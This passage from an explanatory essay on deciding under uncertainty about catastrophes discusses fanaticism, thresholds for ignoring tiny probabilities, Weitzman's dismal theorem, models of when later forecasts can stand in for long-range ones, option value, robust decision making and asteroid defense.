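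A commenter replies that survivors of a nuclear war might become more peaceful, or that aliens with better values might take humanity's place. Someone who made the opposite judgment call would be just as confident, and there is no record of whose intuitions about effects over all time are accurate. By contrast, people's beliefs about jumping off cliffs are trustworthy because those who got them wrong died. This is a good objection to confidence about a war's total effect, but it does not weaken the prediction that a nuclear war would kill a great many people this century, and that prediction is enough for most purposes.

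Greaves raises a different doubt. Governments deciding whether to go to war, and students choosing a degree, also face reasons on both sides that they can't weigh precisely. Most of them make a judgment and accept it. If that is sensible for them, a donor who becomes paralyzed may be overreacting, or something else may explain the donor's discomfort.

### Tiny chances of vast stakes

The argument from cluelessness depends largely on the assumption that a minute change in the chance of extinction can outweigh a saved life. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which assumes a 1% chance that very large estimates of the future population are correct. On those figures, reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

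Letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide is called *fanaticism*. Suppose a charity can save 1,000 people for certain, and a stranger proposes a scheme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion. The scheme saves 100,000 people on average, so its expected value is 100 times the charity's. But it would almost certainly save no one, and a stranger could beat any rival project by promising to save more people. Tarsney's calculations about space settlement led him to the same worry.

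Fanaticism is hard to reject. Someone who is certain to save ten people could be offered a series of swaps, each of which cuts the probability of success by 1% of its current value but multiplies the number of people saved by ten. Each swap looks well worth making, but after 2,000 of them, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 540 million. To avoid accepting such a small chance, the person has to turn down one of the swaps, even though it would save ten times as many people for a barely noticeable loss of probability.

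One way to handle tiny probabilities is to treat those below some threshold as zero. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, a risk such men ignore. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the approach but set his own threshold far lower, at about one in two quadrillion.

Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero is the closest thing in decision theory to a principled defense of ignoring long-range risks, but it has serious problems. Kollin and colleagues cite work by Petra Kosonen and Pietro Cibinel showing that versions of it can produce circular rankings and violate *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. For example, suppose two vaccines have the same price and are otherwise identical, except that one has a one-in-a-quintillion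 chance of killing everyone. Someone who rounds that chance to zero has no reason to prefer the other vaccine.

Results can also depend on how finely we describe events. A flood with a 1% chance of happening this year has only about a one in three billion chance of starting in any particular second. A planner who ignored probabilities below one in a million would ignore the flood entirely if they listed each second separately. Grouping all the floods together before applying the threshold avoids this problem, but it requires a rule for which events to group.

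Grouping also matters for people. Suppose a billion donors could each lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a trillion. If they all ignored so small an effect, they would together give up a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. That may be a good reason to apply the threshold to the total effect of a group or policy rather than to one person's share.

Most of the risks in the earlier sections have probabilities far above Monton's threshold. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI is trillions of times larger. Even Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of what a million dollars could do for humanity's survival, one in 50 trillion, is 40 times larger than the threshold. It falls below the threshold only when combined with his one-in-a-million scenario of lasting space settlement. Discounting small probabilities could therefore undermine some arguments about the very far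 future without giving a reason to ignore floods, wars and pandemics in the next century.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, who argued for using the lowest discount rate for the far future, showed in a 2009 paper on climate change that the expected loss from catastrophes can be infinite, a result he called the *dismal theorem*. People estimate the range of possible damage from limited data, so they can't rule out that the true range is much wider than it looks. This gives the distribution a *fat tail*, in which the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss is infinite.

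As a simplified example, suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100, and each larger disaster is ten times as bad as the one before but only five times less likely.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.008% | 8 |

Each row contributes twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If each disaster were 20 times less likely than the one before, the contributions would halve instead and add up to only 2. A record with few large disasters can't reliably show which pattern is right.

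In Weitzman's model, harm has no upper limit because an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach having nothing. The model therefore implies that society should be willing to give up almost everything today for a little more security later. The economist William Nordhaus objected that same year that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero. The second condition implies that people would pay nearly any price to remove a one-in-a-quintillion chance of ruin, which nobody does.

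Weitzman considered putting a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, which makes the expected loss finite but very sensitive to the limit. In the example, if no loss can exceed 100,000, the expected loss is 17, and raising the limit to a million increases it to 35. The theorem also can't help anyone choose between dangers. If climate change and pandemics both have infinite expected losses, comparing those losses doesn't show where to spend the next million dollars.

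The theorem is a poor guide to how much to spend, but it is a useful warning that a planner who leaves out the worst cases because there is little data on them may be leaving out most of the expected loss.

### Small probabilities and unreliable ones

People who call a risk "too speculative" may mean that its probability is tiny or that nobody knows the probability. Either can be true without the other. The figures in the table come from earlier sections, except those for the coins.

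| | Well-supported estimate | Poorly supported estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny probability | 30 heads in a row with a fair coin: one in a billion | A particle collider causing a global disaster: one in 100,000 to one in 50 million |
| Substantial probability | A great flood in the coastal town within a century: 87% | Use of a nuclear weapon in war within a century: 10% to 31% |

The case for discounting small probabilities applies only to the top row, and the rules for imprecise probabilities apply mainly to the right-hand column. Nuclear use is in that column but not in the top row, because every estimate in its range is large. A planner who ignored it as "speculative" would be treating doubt about the estimate as evidence that the event is unlikely.

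People can also make the opposite mistake of giving a strange danger a 1% chance because they can't rule it out. That figure needs as much support as a lower one would. If the probability could reasonably be anywhere from one in a trillion to one in 100, someone using maxmin will treat the danger as a 1% risk, and maximality will permit almost any choice. As with a diffuse prior, the top of the range most needs evidence.

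## When later forecasts can replace long-range ones

A planner who can't tell whether a risk is 10% or 31% may prefer to wait until the answer is clearer. Nobody can say today whether a great flood will hit the coastal town in 2070, but by 2069 the town will need only a one-year forecast. If one-year forecasts are good and the town can prepare within a year, it loses little by not forecasting further ahead. Waiting differs from dismissing the risk because the town keeps watching for floods and expects to act. Whether waiting is safe depends on how quickly and cheaply the town can change its plans.

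### A model of renewed forecasts

The economists Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, modeled how far ahead people need to see when they receive new forecasts in every period. A decision maker repeatedly chooses a number, such as the height of a barrier, and the ideal number changes with conditions. Each period has a cost:

cost = ½ × (choice − ideal choice)² + ½ × α × (choice − previous choice)²

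The adjustment cost, α, determines how expensive it is to change course. The cost rises with the square of each change, so one change of four units costs four times as much as four changes of one unit. Early notice is valuable because it lets people adapt gradually.

The best choice in each period is a weighted average of the previous choice and the ideal choices the decision maker expects now and in every later period. Millner and Heyen's formulas give these weights if costs count 5% less for each period of delay:

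| Adjustment cost α | Previous choice | This period | 1–4 periods ahead | 5–9 periods ahead | 10 or more periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 21% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 72% | 9% | 15% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

Millner and Heyen consider an α of 3 fairly large, but even then conditions ten or more periods ahead hardly affect today's choice. The decision maker will have many chances to adjust before then, with better forecasts each time.

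Millner and Heyen also asked which forecasts are most worth improving. In *Prediction* (2018), which they revised and published in a journal in 2021, they gave a decision maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among all horizons. The decision maker put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment was very expensive and the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future. A small improvement at a single horizon can be worth more if that horizon is distant, because there is more uncertainty to remove and more time to adapt, but this comparison ignores the later forecasts that will replace today's.

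Accuracy one period ahead matters most to someone who has low adjustment costs or cares little about later costs. If adjustment costs are high and the person is patient, the most valuable horizon is further away, though often still only a few periods. A period is the time between forecast updates, so it might be a day for weather or three months for inflation. If a town received new projections and revised its plans only once a decade, four periods would be 40 years.

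### Hurricanes and the limits of the model

Millner and Heyen applied the 2017 model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks. Between 1970 and 2015, the errors shrank at every horizon, most of all at the longest ones. Yet for moderately flexible users, with an α of 1 or less, much of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short horizons. Improvements beyond 48 hours mattered much only to users with an α above about 4. Even for them, improvements beyond 96 hours supplied less than 15% of that gain.

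The model leaves out some features of real hurricanes. It assumes that people can make any change within one period if they spend enough, but a hospital that needs three days to move its patients can't use a 12-hour forecast, however much it spends. It also assumes that the loss from a poor choice depends only on how far the choice is from the ideal, and that people carry on as before after a bad period. These assumptions make it a poor guide to disasters that are permanent or far worse than ordinary mistakes.

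Millner and Heyen think the model suits people and firms adapting to changes they can't control, such as a town facing a warmer climate. They think it is less suited to global decisions about greenhouse gas emissions, which affect the climate itself. Some choices also can't be revised. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and can't switch if the weather is bad.

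Within these limits, the model shows that an uncertain future doesn't by itself create a need for long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His colleagues found that their forecasts for the following month were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". The general could have planned with the average weather for the month and adjusted as better forecasts arrived.

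### Comparing warning time with response time

A practical test is to compare how far ahead a useful warning arrives with how long it takes to respond. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of 1,000. Doing nothing costs 10 a year on average. Permanent protection costs 5 a year and prevents the whole loss.

The town could instead respond only when forecasters warn of a disaster within a year. Each response costs 20, the warnings catch 80% of disasters, and there is one false alarm for every true warning. The average yearly cost is

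0.01 × [20% × 1,000 + 80% × 2 × 20] = 0.01 × [200 + 32] ≈ 2.3

The 200 comes from disasters that arrive without warning, and the 32 from responses to true and false alarms. Waiting is much cheaper than permanent protection, provided the town can respond within a year. If a response takes five years, one-year warnings are worthless:

| Policy | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 |
| Permanent protection | 5 |
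| Wait for a one-year warning, if a response takes less than a year | 2.3 |
| Wait for a one-year warning, if a response takes five years | 10 |

The forecasts are equally skillful in the last two rows. A one-year skill horizon is long enough for a town that plans to put up temporary barriers, but far too short for a town that would have to move uphill.

Having enough time isn't always sufficient. With the other figures unchanged, relying on warnings costs less than permanent protection only if the warnings catch at least 52% of disasters. If the loss were above 2,340 instead of 1,000, permanent protection would be cheaper even with timely warnings, because of the losses from missed disasters. People also have to act on the warnings, and many in Kamaishi did not.

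Forecasters can often give earlier warnings by accepting more mistakes. Millner and Heyen quote infectious disease researchers who describe this trade-off. Long-range outbreak forecasts are vague but leave time to prepare, while systems that detect the first cases are precise but leave little time. In the example, five-year warnings might catch 30% of disasters, with nine false alarms for each true one. A town that needed five years to respond would then pay an average of 7.6 a year, which is better than doing nothing but still more than permanent protection costs.

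Shortening the response may be easier than improving the forecasts. If the town could get ready within a year by spending 1 a year on trained crews and stored materials, it could use the original warnings at a total cost of 3.3 a year. This would be cheaper than permanent protection, but the town would have to start paying before anyone had forecast a disaster.

### Irreversible choices

Waiting has a further advantage when acting now would permanently rule out other choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher modeled this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where people learn something between an early decision and a later one.

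For example, suppose developers want to fill in a marsh beside the coastal town, which would bring a gain of 10. The marsh is equally likely to provide flood protection worth 16 or none, so its average value is 8. If the council had to decide once and for all, it should approve the plan, because the average net gain is 2.

Now suppose hydrologists will know the answer in five years, and that waiting would reduce the developers' gain to 9. The council will then keep the marsh if it turns out to be valuable, and let the developers fill it in if not. The average gain from waiting is half of 9, or 4.5, which is 2.5 more than the gain from approving the plan today. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the council cares only about averages.

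Option value can also favor acting early. A town that puts off building a sea wall keeps its money, but it can't bring back people who drown in the meantime. Extinction would end every later option. Delay is useful only if the new information is likely to arrive before the harm and could change the decision. For example, a city would gain little by putting off stronger buildings until seismologists learn to predict earthquakes.

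A council can sometimes pay a small amount to keep open the option of building protection later. It might buy the strip of land that a future sea wall would need, before someone builds houses there.

### Plans that work in many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed a method for choosing such plans, called *robust decision making*, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use computer models to test plans against many possible futures. They look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them, find the futures in which it fails, and revise it. Plans often do well in these tests if people can change them as they learn more.

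One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the difference between a plan's cost in some future and the cost of the best plan for that future. In this invented example, the costs include flood damage and are in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Sea hardly rises | Moderate rise | Severe rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
| High wall now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Low wall that the town can raise later | 20 | 35 | 80 | 20 |

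The low wall is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it never costs over $20 million more than the best plan for that future. Under the maxmin rule, the high wall would be the better choice because its highest cost is $60 million, compared with $80 million for the low wall.

The answer depends on which futures the analysts include. An extreme rise might cost $400 million with no wall, $300 million with the low wall and $150 million with the high wall. If the analysts include it, the low wall's largest regret becomes $150 million, and the high wall becomes the better choice by this measure. Whether to include that future depends partly on how likely it is, so the analysts still have to make some judgments about probability. They also need a sound model of how each plan would perform, and they can't test a plan that nobody has thought of. The method is most useful when a flexible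 plan costs little more than a rigid one, and less useful when every available plan fails badly in some plausible future.

### Asteroid defense

Astronomers use forecasts for the asteroids they have found and base rates for those they haven't. They calculate an orbit by finding the path that best fits all the observations, and the result becomes much more accurate as observations accumulate, according to NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch*. The European Space Agency's (ESA) *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) reports that software then checks each known object for possible impacts over at least the next century. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* counts 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and lists 2,221 objects with some chance of hitting the Earth. Most of these are very small, and the chances are usually far below 1%.

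Later observations often settle whether a predicted risk is real long before anyone has to act. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* reports that radar measurements in March 2021 ruled out a collision in 2068 with Apophis, an asteroid about 375 meters across. The measurements reduced the uncertainty about its position during a close pass in 2029 from hundreds of kilometers to a few. Radar observations of another asteroid, in 2020, ruled out seven possible impacts between 2086 and 2101. In both cases astronomers could safely wait for better data because the possible impacts were decades away.

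Later forecasts can't replace long-range ones for an asteroid that nobody has found. The table combines an undated NASA count with impact rates from *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the whole population of near-Earth objects.

| Diameter | Found | Estimated still to find | Impacts per million years, found and unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 874 | 50 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Over 140 m | 11,373 | 14,000 | 42–52 |

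Astronomers have found nearly all of the larger group but only about 45% of all asteroids over 140 meters. If undiscovered asteroids are as likely to hit the Earth as known ones, the chance that one of them will do so in the next century is about 0.26%. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates a higher rate of about 90 impacts per million years, which would raise the chance to 0.5%. Both probabilities are usable, even though they differ by a factor of about two and the undiscovered asteroids' orbits are completely unknown.

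An asteroid survey can replace the base rate of impacts with a forecast for each object it finds. Finding 90% of the asteroids over 140 meters would reduce the chance of an impact by an undiscovered one to between 0.05% and 0.09% per century. Most of the new discoveries would be harmless, but if one were on course to hit the Earth, astronomers would probably have years or decades of warning.

Congress set NASA a goal of finding 90% by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the agency had found about 45% by April 2025. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion infrared telescope, in 2028 and to meet the goal within 10 to 12 years of operation, around 2040. The telescope was still under development in October 2026, according to NASA (2026).

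Without such surveys, the warning can come too late to be useful. The Inspector General reports that astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 meters across on the same day in 2019 that it passed closer to Earth than the Moon is. They found another, 50 to 200 meters across, only after it had passed Earth in 2020.

NASA showed that asteroids can be deflected when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a 151-meter asteroid that circles a larger one, in 2022 and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. But The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that nobody currently has a way to deflect a threatening asteroid. ESA's Hera spacecraft took more than two years to reach Dimorphos after launch, so building and sending a new deflector would probably take several years.

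The push also needs time to work. If a spacecraft changed an asteroid's speed by one centimeter per second, the asteroid would drift about 315 kilometers each year from where it would otherwise have been, ignoring orbital effects that can magnify the change. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to shift by the Earth's radius. A harder push would need less time, and having a spacecraft already built would save some of the years before launch. If astronomers found the asteroid only a few weeks before impact, governments could still evacuate the expected impact area.
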